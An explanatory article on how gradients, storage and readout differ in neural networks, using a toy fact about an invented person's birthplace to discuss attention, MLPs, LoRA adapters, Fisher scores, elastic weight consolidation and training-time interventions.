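# Telling the parts of a neural network that shape its learning from the parts that store a concept

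## Two ways a part of a network can matter to a concept

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of examples. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A trained language model can finish sentences about people and cities that appeared in its training examples, so its weights must hold information about them in some form.

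Researchers often look for that information with gradients, which set how far training moves each weight. But a part of a network can have a large gradient, or control the gradients of other parts, without storing anything about the concept, and a part that does store the concept can have a gradient close to zero. The distinction comes from several separate lines of research and has no settled name, so *gradient-relevant*, *concept-storing* and *readout component*, defined below, are working labels.

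### Weights, activations and gradients

A network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The weights must therefore store what the model has learned about a person, and this information appears in the activations only while the model processes a relevant sentence.

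Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If "Shanghai" is a single token in the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", a model that gives it a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6 on that token, and a model that gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.7. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with small changes in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text.

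Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all these gradients at once. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the network one layer at a time, passing an error signal from each layer to the one before it. Each layer's gradient is computed from the error signal that reaches it and the activations it received on the forward pass, so a layer that no error signal reaches does not learn.

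Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. With h for the stream, and leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several heads. Each head computes how strongly a position should draw on each earlier position, and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately: it multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often doing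 the factual recall. It also notes that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. "Component" therefore has to cover more than neurons. It can mean a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in weight space, which is a fixed pattern of changes across many weights at once.

### One birthplace, three roles

The sentence about Zhu comes from an experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers, with eight layers by default, on biographies of invented people. Every person had a birthplace and five other attributes. The name and the kind of attribute always came before the value, so a model could predict the right city only by recalling it.

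Drawing on earlier studies of trained models, Zucchet and colleagues describe how the recall works. Early attention gathers the parts of the name at the last name token. The MLPs at that position act as a lookup table: given a representation of Zhu, they add what the model knows about Zhu to the residual stream. Late attention then picks out the birthplace and carries it to the position where the model has to predict the city. Three roles are at work here:

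- A *gradient-relevant component* receives a large gradient, or determines the gradient that other components receive.
- A *concept-storing component* has learned weights that hold information specific to a concept or fact.
- A *readout component* fetches or passes on stored information without holding it.

The MLPs at the name store Zhu's birthplace. The late attention head reads it out, and the same head can do this for everyone in the data. During training, the head also helps the MLPs learn the birthplace. The error arises where the model predicts the city, and it travels back to the name along the same attention link that later carries the city forward. Zucchet and colleagues argue that without this link, the error spreads over irrelevant tokens and learning stalls. The MLPs can therefore hardly learn Zhu's birthplace until the head works, even though the head stores nothing about Zhu.

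An experiment with fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) supports this division of labour. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns stayed stable. A small network without attention showed much the same collapse on a toy recall task, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. This evidence is indirect, because attention patterns show only how strongly positions draw on one another. The weights that determine *what* a head copies could have changed without altering the patterns.

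Larger models divide storage and readout less neatly between MLPs and attention heads. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught a 7-billion-parameter model invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They separated the components that store a fact as weight changes from the upstream and downstream components that query and process it. MLPs did much of the storing, as expected, but late attention heads also stored some of the new information. MLPs can also act as readouts. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, analyzed the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, and concluded that its supposed fact-storing neurons don't store facts but amplify or suppress signals that attention has already delivered, though the result covers only that layer of that model.

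For Zhu's birthplace, the jobs can combine in these ways:

| Component | Gradient-relevant? | Holds the birthplace? | Fetches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP weights at the name, while the model learns the fact | yes | increasingly | no |
| The same MLP weights, once the model is nearly certain of Shanghai | hardly | yes | no |
| Late attention head that only copies the city forward | yes, during learning | no | yes |
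| Late attention head that has also taken up part of the fact | yes, during learning | partly | yes |

Once the model assigns nearly all its probability to the correct answer, the MLP weights receive almost no gradient because little error remains, but they still store the fact. An attention head that both fetches and stores a fact counts as concept-storing under the definitions above.

### Influence, writing and storage

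Much of the trouble with gradient scores comes from running together questions that need different evidence:

- Where would a small change alter the output?
- Where did training write?
- Where is the information now?

A gradient taken on the finished model measures only how small changes to a part affect the output. A small change to the late attention head shifts the probability of Shanghai, although the head stores nothing specific to Zhu.

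To find where training wrote new information, one has to compare the weights before and after. This comparison can mislead because, as Feng and colleagues point out, fine-tuning changes every component, but only some of the changes matter when someone later asks about the implications of the new fact. The information may also move after training first writes it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm persisted, and the components that store a concept might change in the same way.

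Finding where the information is currently stored requires intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from another input or model. Neither method, when applied to a finished model, shows what learning depended on. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by attending to what followed last time. If ablating such a head from a finished model destroys the ability, then the ability depends on the head at that moment. But testing whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop requires intervening while the network learns.

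### What it means to store a fact

In the broadest sense, nearly every weight stores something. *Nested Learning* (2025) counts any update that an input causes as a stored memory. It even applies this idea to momentum, a running record of past gradients that many training procedures use to steady their updates. By this definition, the weights that training changed are the weights that store memories, so we can't test whether the two differ. The definition is reasonable for thinking about learning in general, but it doesn't help us find where a network stores Zhu's birthplace.

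Zucchet and colleagues use a narrower notion, reserving "knowledge" for information that a model can use independently of the wording it was trained on, and "memorization" for information tied to particular sentences. So they tested the model on each person with sentence templates that had not appeared with that person in training.

Even under the narrower notion, a fact may not have a small set of weights to itself. For example, let the pair of numbers (1, 1) represent Zhu's name, and (1, −1) the name of a second invented person, Ruiz. Let (3, 1) represent Shanghai and (1, 3) Cairo, where Ruiz was born. A weight matrix with 2 and 1 in its top row, and 2 and −1 in its bottom row, gives the right city for each name, using all four weights both times. Multiplying it by Zhu's pair gives (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), which is Shanghai. Multiplying it by Ruiz's pair gives (2 − 1, 2 + 1) = (1, 3), which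 is Cairo.

Setting the top-right weight to zero changes the outputs to (2, 1) for Zhu and (2, 3) for Ruiz. Both are slightly off but still nearer to the right city than to the wrong one. If we restore that weight and instead subtract 1.5 from each weight in the top row and 0.5 from each in the bottom row, Zhu's output falls to (0, 0) and Ruiz's stays at (1, 3). Zhu's birthplace is stored along a direction in weight space rather than in a single weight. In a real network the representations of different names overlap, so a subtraction that removed one person's birthplace would also change the outputs for other people.

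*AI Engram* (2026) treats this entanglement as the central obstacle to removing, inserting or auditing knowledge, and borrows its tests from neuroscience, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory. Removing the trace must remove the concept (necessity), injecting it must impart the concept (sufficiency), and unrelated knowledge must survive (specificity). The fourth criterion is reactivation, which in brain research means that the cells active during learning become active again at recall. In the toy matrix, the direction that encodes Zhu's birthplace meets the first three criteria, but none of the four weights does so alone.

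Some researchers doubt that a fact in a large model has a location even in this looser sense. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recalling a single fact usually takes several layers, not always adjacent, and that most facts have a backup route. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that recalling the same fact depends on different neurons and heads when the form of the question changes, say from an open question to multiple choice. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), however, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, identified single neurons that act as access points to a named person or place. Suppressing one makes the model lose its facts about that entity. They report that such neurons are common but not universal, and clearest for popular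 entities.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to Zhu's name could give access to everything the model knows about Zhu without storing any of it. A layer that is necessary for recall may only transform information stored elsewhere, and Hochman and colleagues include this possibility in their account of what such a layer does. Even if recall needs several layers, the fact may not be spread over all of them. Elhelo and colleagues similarly caution that, in their method, a set of components that restores the right answer need not encode the whole fact.

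### Why it matters for editing, unlearning and auditing

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it. ROME, a classic method, uses an activation-patching test to choose an MLP, then adds a simple pattern of changes to the MLP's output matrix, the same kind of change as the subtraction in the toy example. If the model also stores Zhu's birthplace elsewhere, the edit may succeed for "Zhu is a native of" but fail on a multiple-choice question about it, a problem Elhelo and colleagues warn about.

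Confusing the parts that retrieve information with the parts that store it does the most harm in unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model altogether. Disabling the late attention head stops the model from producing "Shanghai", but the MLPs still store it. Barez and colleagues describe conventional unlearning methods as brittle in a similar way, because they suppress a concept's expression without eliminating the concept, and the model may later relearn it or begin to express it again. This matters little for a birthplace, but if the information is instructions for making a toxin, anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to recover them.

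An auditor checking whether a model still has some piece of information faces the same problem. A model that fails one form of question about Zhu may pass another, or may reach the answer through step-by-step reasoning, so one failed question is weak evidence that the information is missing. A near-zero gradient on the sentence about Zhu is even weaker evidence, because a model that has learned the birthplace perfectly would also produce one.

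## What the gradient of a weight is made of

The gradient on a well-learned fact is near zero because of how backpropagation computes gradients. The same computation also explains how a part that never changes can control what other parts learn.

### An input times an error signal

Suppose a layer turns an input x into an output z = Wx. Its i-th output number is

z_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + …

The weight W_ij appears only in z_i, where it multiplies x_j. Raising W_ij by a small amount therefore raises z_i by x_j times that amount. The error signal δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with z_i, so the chain rule of calculus gives

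gradient of W_ij = δ_i·x_j

The gradient of the whole matrix is δxᵀ, the outer product of the error signal and the input, which is like a multiplication table with δ down the side and x along the top. If the text has several tokens, the matrix processes each of them, and the gradient is the sum of their tables. W does not appear in the formula, so its current values affect the gradient only through the output they produce.

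In the toy matrix from the previous section, the gradient does not single out the damaged weight. Setting the top-right weight to zero changes the output for Zhu from (3, 1) to (2, 1). If the loss is half the squared distance from the right answer, the error signal is the output minus the target, or (−1, 0). Zhu's input is (1, 1), so both weights in the top row have a gradient of −1, although only the second is damaged. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 changes the top row from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5). This restores Shanghai for Zhu and leaves the output for Ruiz unchanged, slightly off, but it does not restore the original weights of 2 and 1.

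### How later weights shape earlier gradients

The error signal is easy to compute at the end of a language model. For each token in the vocabulary, it is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the correct token is Shanghai and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the error signal for that token is −0.99.

If an earlier layer's output z passes through a nonlinear function f and then through the next layer's weights W′, its error signal is

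δ = f′(z) × (W′ᵀδ′)

where δ′ is the next layer's error signal, f′ is the slope of f, and the multiplication goes number by number. Repeating this step multiplies in the weights of one layer after another, so the gradient of an early weight depends on all the weights between it and the output.

This gives a frozen layer a good deal of influence over what other layers learn. In a network with two weights in a row, y = w2·w1·x, with x = 1, a target t and the loss ½(y − t)², the gradient of w1 is (y − t)·w2. If the target is 1 and w2 is frozen at 0.5, gradient descent takes w1 to 2. If w2 is frozen at −0.5, w1 ends up at −2, and if w2 is frozen at 0, w1 stays wherever it started because w2 passes no error signal back to it. The frozen weight contains no information about the target, yet it determines what w1 learns and whether it learns at all. It is therefore gradient-relevant even though training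 never updates it. In a transformer, attention also directs the error signal, as it did for Zhu's birthplace.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) analyzes a transformer whose weights all start at zero. In the first training step, only the output matrix has a nonzero gradient, and it learns which tokens tend to follow which. The value matrix, which transforms whatever attention copies, stays at zero for that step. Two other matrices, whose gradients pass through the value matrix, stay at zero for the second step as well. Practical models start from random weights, so their gradients are rarely exactly zero. But the example shows that a matrix's gradient can be zero because of the state of the other weights, regardless of how important the matrix eventually becomes.

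### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources, and it contains a clear example of a part that shapes learning without storing much. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. The matrix A compresses the input to a short list of numbers, perhaps 64 of them, and B expands that list to the full output size. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

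Let G = δxᵀ be the gradient that W would receive if it were trainable. Leaving out a constant factor, the chain rule gives

gradient of A = BᵀG

gradient of B = GAᵀ = δ(Ax)ᵀ

B is zero at the start, so A receives no gradient, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*. The gradient of B is the error signal times the input as compressed by A, so B can learn only from the parts of the input that A preserves.

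In the toy example, suppose A has a single row, (1, −1). It turns Ruiz's pair, (1, −1), into 2 and James Frida Zhu's pair, (1, 1), into 0. B can learn a new birthplace for Ruiz, but a sentence about Zhu gives it no gradient. If the training data contain only sentences about Zhu, B stays at zero, and so A never changes either. Real adapters have many random rows, so they are very unlikely to lose an input completely, but they still lose part of it. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes the general case, in which an adapter with A frozen passes every full gradient G through one fixed compression, AᵀA. Ordinary adapters, which train both matrices, do nearly the same when the steps are small, because A hardly changes at first.

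In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly and compared the resulting matrices. When runs had the same starting point but different tasks, the A matrices were similar and the B matrices differed. When runs had the same task but different starting points, the reverse was true. They also found that training only B, with A left random, worked about as well as training both, whereas freezing B and training A did worse. Their explanation is that a random A discards part of the input, which is often redundant, while a random B restricts the outputs the adapter can produce.

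A frozen random A can't store anything about the task. Yet ablating it from the finished model would remove the effect of everything the adapter had learned, because B would no longer receive any input. Anyone who relied on ablation alone might conclude that A stored the task.

### Gradient size depends on how the function is written

The dependence runs both ways. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, notes that the gradients of A and B depend on each other's magnitudes, and the same is true of any two weights in a row. The two-weight network makes this easy to see:

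| w1 | w2 | Target | Output | Gradient of w1 | Gradient of w2 | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 for both |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 for both |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 for both |

The networks in the first two rows compute the same function, since both multiply their input by 1. But someone who used gradient size to find the most important weight would choose w2 in the first network and w1 in the second.

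Larger networks can also be rescaled without changing their output, in every layer that uses ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same, but it makes the gradients of the incoming weights a tenth as large and those of the outgoing weights ten times as large. Differences in raw gradients between layers therefore partly reflect arbitrary choices of scale.

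Multiplying each weight by its gradient removes this problem, as the last column shows. The product is also a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would fall if the weight were zero. In the first two rows the estimate is 1, but the true fall is ½ because the loss is curved. The estimate is worse in the third row, where it is 0 even though setting either weight to zero would take the output from 1 to 0 and raise the loss from 0 to ½. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path instead of taking a single one at the end, is partly a response to this failure.

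Zhang and colleagues measured how uneven gradients are in practice. They averaged the squared gradients of the attention and MLP matrices in two 8-billion-parameter language models and adjusted the result for how much of the gradient an adapter would receive. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, just one of the 252 matrices, the second MLP matrix of an early layer, accounted for 15–18% of the total. They attribute this large share to both factors of the outer product, an input concentrated in a few numbers and a large error signal.

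The peak was there before any fine-tuning, and it stayed in the same place whether the data were general instructions, mathematics or code. It was just as prominent for the other data, so it can hardly show where the model stores mathematics. Still, an adapter on that one matrix, with 0.7% of the usual number of trainable parameters, performed better on average than adapters spread throughout the model. In the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score over a set of general benchmarks rose from 58.2 to 61.8. After such training the matrix stores what the adapter learned, but only because the researchers let nothing else change.

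Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, found that gradients from some parts of an image generator were much more useful than those from other parts for identifying influential training examples, so they learned a separate weight for each part's gradients.

### When there is nothing left to correct

In the third row of the table, the output equals the target, so y − t is zero and both gradients vanish. The function and weights are the same as in the first row, and only the target has changed.

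Language models approach this state without quite reaching it. When the probability of the correct token rises from 50% to 99.9%, its error signal shrinks from −0.5 to −0.001, and the gradients of all the weights behind it shrink too. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how language models choose among German definite articles such as *der*, *die* and *das*, uses a method that compresses gradients into a single number and then turns that number into a change to the weights. The method was unstable at first because the models often gave the right article a probability so close to 1 that the gradients for it were near zero. The study solved this by computing gradients towards a different article, one to which the model gave a low probability.

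In the two-weight network, this means moving the target from 1 back to 0, which restores the gradients in the first row. A well-learned concept then gives a usable signal, but that signal still measures a weight's influence rather than whether the weight stores the concept.

### Averaged squared gradients

A gradient on one example is a noisy measure, and averaging over many examples has its own difficulty: near the end of training, positive and negative gradients tend to cancel out. Squaring each gradient before averaging prevents this. If the model's own predictions supply the labels, the result for a weight θ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

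F = average over inputs x, and over labels y drawn from the model's predictions for x, of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ)²

The Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in θ. Many implementations use each example's true label instead of a label sampled from the model's predictions, and call the result the *empirical Fisher*. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that this substitution makes the name misleading.

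The two versions part ways just when a model has learned its examples well. Take a choice between two answers, with a model that gives the correct one a probability of 1 − ε. Let z be the score that controls this probability. The slope of log p with respect to z is ε for the correct label and −(1 − ε) for the wrong one. Using only the true label gives a squared gradient of ε². Sampling from the model gives

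(1 − ε)·ε² + ε·(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε)

With ε at 1%, the true-label version is 0.0001 and the sampled version is 0.0099, or 99 times as large. Nearly all of the sampled version's total comes from the one sampled label in a hundred that is wrong. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) was right that a confident, well-trained classifier's sampled labels would almost always be the true ones, but it argued from this that the two versions should behave alike.

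Both versions shrink towards zero here, but at different speeds. With a squared-error loss, by contrast, Kunstner and colleagues show that the true-label version goes to zero as the errors do, while the sampled version does not depend on the errors. For the two-weight network in the third row of the table, the true-label scores are both 0. The sampled scores, assuming noise with a variance of 1, are 0.25 for w1 and 4 for w2, which reflects the output's dependence on both weights. These scores would also swap if the two weights swapped values, so drawing labels from the model fixes the vanishing gradient but not the problem of scale.

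Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones, uses these scores. After each task it computes a score for every weight, and during later training it penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its score. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, looked at the true-label scores of the final layer of an image classifier. For images of one class, almost all the scores were near zero, even for the weights that produced that class's output score. They fixed this by reversing the sign of the output scores before computing the loss, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. In a test with four image-and-text tasks in sequence, accuracy on the second task fell from 73% to 52% by the end under ordinary EWC, and to 67% with the correction.

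Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to how the average weighs its examples. Each example counts in proportion to the square of its error at the output, so true-label scores can mostly reflect the examples the model gets wrong. Examples the model fits well barely count, although later training can still make the model forget them. In a small demonstration, Wiest deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training points, and those points supplied 78% of the total true-label score. Dividing out the size of each example's error reduced their share to about 5%.

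The effect on accuracy varies. Wiest's correction raised accuracy on an image benchmark by 2 percentage points and made little difference on a set of language tasks. In the same study, Liu and Chang's correction did worse than plain EWC on that image benchmark, but much better on a task that involved outlining objects. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions of the calculation on a sequence of small image tasks. An exact average over the model's predictions gave 84.9% accuracy, the true-label version gave 83.3%, and training without protection gave 69.5%. So even the shrunken scores rank weights well enough to be useful, provided the penalty is rescaled to match. They rank weights by how risky each one is to move, which is a reasonable basis for preventing forgetting but a weaker one for choosing weights to erase,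 as some unlearning methods do.

### Reading gradients as words

All of these scores reduce a gradient to its size. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) tried to read the gradient's content in *Backward Lens*. They built on the logit lens, an earlier technique that multiplies a vector from the middle of a model by the model's output matrix, as though the vector came from the last layer, and lists the tokens that score highest.

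Gradients are feasible to read because they are sums of outer products, one for each token. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, far too many to read one by one, but its gradient on a six-token prompt is a sum of only six outer products. The six inputs and six error signals that form them fully determine the gradient.

Katz and colleagues examined a single training step that teaches a model to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". At the output, the error signal is negative for "Paris" and slightly positive for every other token. Passing it back through the output matrix gives a weighted sum of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), dominated by the embedding of "Paris" with a minus sign. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the update adds "Paris". In GPT-2 Small, the error signals decoded to "Paris" in most layers, or to related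 words such as "Macron".

The gradient of an MLP's first matrix consists of copies of its inputs, which the update adds to or subtracts from the neurons so that they respond more or less strongly to the same input. The gradient of the second matrix consists of error signals, which move the neurons' output towards the new answer. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift". In GPT-2 XL, the largest error signals fell on the subject's tokens in the early layers and on the prompt's last token between about a quarter and halfway through the model. Most other positions contributed almost nothing.

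They then tested whether this account could replace backpropagation. For 1,000 edits, they skipped the backward pass and updated one MLP matrix by adding the outer product of the last token's input and the new answer's embedding. On the edited prompts, this worked about as well as the leading editing methods of the time. It did worse than ROME on paraphrases, and they caution that it may shift the output rather than edit the fact.

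A readable word in a layer's gradient shows what one step of training would write there, not where the model stores what it already knows about Obama. "Paris" appears in the gradient because the researchers chose it as the target, and if they had chosen "Cairo", the same layers would have shown "Cairo". The model's existing beliefs do leave some trace. When the edit changed "Pikachu is a type of" to end in "music", the error signal also contained "Pokémon", which the update would have subtracted. But "Pokémon" appears because the model currently predicts it, and the residual stream carries the same output error back to the MLPs of every layer, whether or not they helped store the fact.

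Even as a description of writing, it covers only the simple case of one prompt, one step, and plain gradient descent. Katz and colleagues note that optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each weight separately, would change this description. A later paper, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), instead takes the total change in a weight matrix over a course of training on rewards and keeps the largest component that is an outer product of two vectors. One vector picks out the inputs that trigger the change, and the other is what the change adds to the output. This component is part of what training wrote to the matrix, and it leaves out whatever the matrix held beforehand.

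## Parts that a network needs in order to learn

A frozen weight can determine what another weight learns, and the gradient formula is enough to show this in a network with two weights. In a larger network, the formula gives only the next small step, so it can't show whether a network missing some part would still work after thousands of training steps.

Ablating the finished network can't show this either. Learning may have depended on a part that the network no longer uses, in which case ablating it changes little. The network may also collapse without a part that learning never needed. If that part had been absent from the start, the network would have come to rely on something else. In a *training-time intervention*, which avoids both problems, researchers fix, remove or replace a component while the network learns and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

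### Clamping a circuit while it forms

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, applied this method to induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. They trained transformers with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the pictures, and the network had to give that picture's label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the weights could not store the answer.

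In the circuit that solves this task, a head in the first layer copies each picture's information forward to the label that follows it. An induction head in the second layer then finds which of these copies matches the repeated picture and copies its label to the output. For a long time the networks guessed between the two labels they were shown and were right half the time. Then their accuracy jumped to more than 99.9%.

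Removing any one second-layer head from the trained network made almost no difference. Even removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered performance by only about one percentage point. Yet the network reached 98% with Head 3 as its only second-layer head, and did about as well with the other seven and no Head 3. The heads are redundant, meaning that several do the same job, so removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant.

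Singh and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with the other second-layer heads switched off. Every head learned to solve the task alone, but later than the full set did. One head is therefore enough, and the others speed up learning. Ablating heads in the finished network could have shown that the extra heads were not needed by then, but not that they had sped up learning. How quickly a head learned alone also did not reliably predict how early it emerged in the full network. Head 1 was one of the slower heads when trained alone, but it was the second to emerge when all the heads were trained together.

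To explain the sudden jump, they clamped parts of the circuit. From the first training step, they replaced selected activations with the ones a perfect circuit would produce, and let gradient descent train everything else. They illustrate the idea with a product of three vectors, but three single numbers are enough to show it. Let the output be abc, the target 1 and the loss ½(abc − 1)², so that

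gradient of a = (abc − 1)·bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the loss plateaus at first because each number's gradient stays small until the other two grow. The initial gradient is about −0.01 for each of a, b and c. We measure time as the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size. The loss takes about 8 units to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, then only 1.4 more to drop below 0.04. If we clamp b and c at 1, the gradient of a starts at −0.9, about ninety times as large, and the loss falls smoothly to the same level in about 1.2 units.

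The real circuit behaved similarly. Clamping the attention of a first-layer head to the previous token barely changed the jump. Clamping the whole first layer shortened it from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When it only had to learn matching, with the first layer and the copying both clamped, the loss fell nearly smoothly too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits, which pass the picture forward, match it, and copy the label. Adding more kinds of picture delayed the jump by slowing down matching, which earlier work had concentrated on. Adding more possible labels delayed it by slowing down copying, which earlier work had assumed was easy.

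A method that takes less compute is to train normally, save checkpoints and then intervene on each one. In the three-number example, this means setting b and c to 1 at each checkpoint and calculating the loss. The loss still falls slowly at first and quickly later, because training changed a while b and c were small. Singh and colleagues found the same thing in their transformers, where measurements on checkpoints showed a sudden jump even for copying. Intervening on a checkpoint causally tests what the network is using at that point in training, but a series of these tests gives only correlational evidence about what learning depends on.

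Clamping has problems too. Fixing the first layer's weights at trained values was a poor substitute for clamping its activations. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a run with the same random initialization than when they came from a different run, although both sets of weights worked. This is because the first layer passes information to the second through particular directions in the residual stream, and those directions depend on the initialization. A clamp can also remove more than the researcher intends. Making one first-layer head attend only to the previous token was harmless, but doing this to all eight slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them had been contributing to the copying.

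### Why facts wait for attention

The picture task tests learning but not the storage of facts, since every answer is in the context. Zucchet and colleagues intervened on a model that had to do both. Their default model for the invented biographies had 44 million weights outside the embeddings, and each person's birthplace was chosen at random from 800 cities. A model that has learned the list of cities but nothing about individual people has an average loss of ln 800, or about 6.7, on birthplaces. It can only get a lower loss by storing information about particular people.

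Learning went through three phases. The model's loss soon fell to the level expected of a model that knows the general statistics but nothing about individual people. The loss then stayed at that level for a time almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, the model began to connect people with their attributes, and the loss fell again. The phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a recurrent network without attention. So these phases can occur without attention, though attention is the mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues tested in detail.

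To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various stages. Then they started again from the original untrained weights, but at every layer the new model used the attention pattern that a saved copy produced on the same text. The new model therefore did not have to learn where to attend, but it still had to learn what to copy, what to store in its MLPs and how to produce an answer. Gradients did not flow into the reference model, so it did not change.

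With attention patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. When the patterns came from partway through the plateau, the new model learned faster the later they were taken. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attended mostly to the words that reveal which attribute comes next, such as "is a native of", and largely ignored the name. This helps a model learn which answers are cities, but makes it harder to learn which city belongs to Zhu.

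Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by how the error signal travels back to the name. Along the path that copies information forward, an earlier token receives error signal in proportion to the attention on it. If attention is spread evenly over 20 tokens, the last token of Zhu's name receives 5% of the signal. If that token gets 90% of the attention, the signal is 18 times as strong. With even attention, most of the signal goes to words that occur in everyone's biography. One sentence pushes the MLPs at those words towards Shanghai and the next pushes them towards Cairo, so they can learn little more than the general statistics.

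The model's attention fits this account, since attention from the point of prediction to the name was low early on and rose throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the evidence is correlational. They mostly relied on a single run for each setting, though they repeated the basic three-phase result with five random starts.

The transplant is stronger evidence because it tested how changing the attention affected learning. But it does not isolate the backward route, because the transplanted attention both sent errors back to the name and carried the MLPs' output forward from the name to the prediction. Because this attention is also the readout, ablating it in a trained model would stop recall even if learning had never needed it.

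What the attention layers learn from data about some people helps the model learn about others. When a few people appeared much more often than the rest, the plateau was shorter, although too much imbalance did harm. Zucchet and colleagues therefore designed a schedule that trained the model on a small group first and then on the whole population. The final model had learned more than one trained on everyone from the start, especially when the population was large.

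A theory of how models learn facts supports part of this explanation. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analyze a one-layer transformer that predicts an answer by adding up the associations of the tokens before it. Let y be how strongly "Zhu" supports "Shanghai", z the attention on "Zhu", and p the probability the model gives "Shanghai". When Shanghai is the right answer, one training step changes y by

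learning rate × z × (1 − p)

Attention multiplies the update, so if a name gets no attention, the model doesn't learn which city goes with it, however large the error. The attention on a token in turn grows when the token's associations already favour the right answer over the wrong ones. If both start small, each slows the other's growth, as with the numbers in the product abc.

But Wang and colleagues explain the plateau itself differently. The words in the sentence templates occur far more often than any one name, so the model learns their associations first and relies on the template until it has learned the associations for the names. In a model with 160 million weights, they found that answers to the same template were more alike during the plateau than at the end of training, as this explanation predicts. Rare names and misdirected errors could both contribute to the delay. The theory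 can't be used to determine how much each contributes, because it assumes that attention changes much more slowly than the associations and treats attention as fixed while the associations form.

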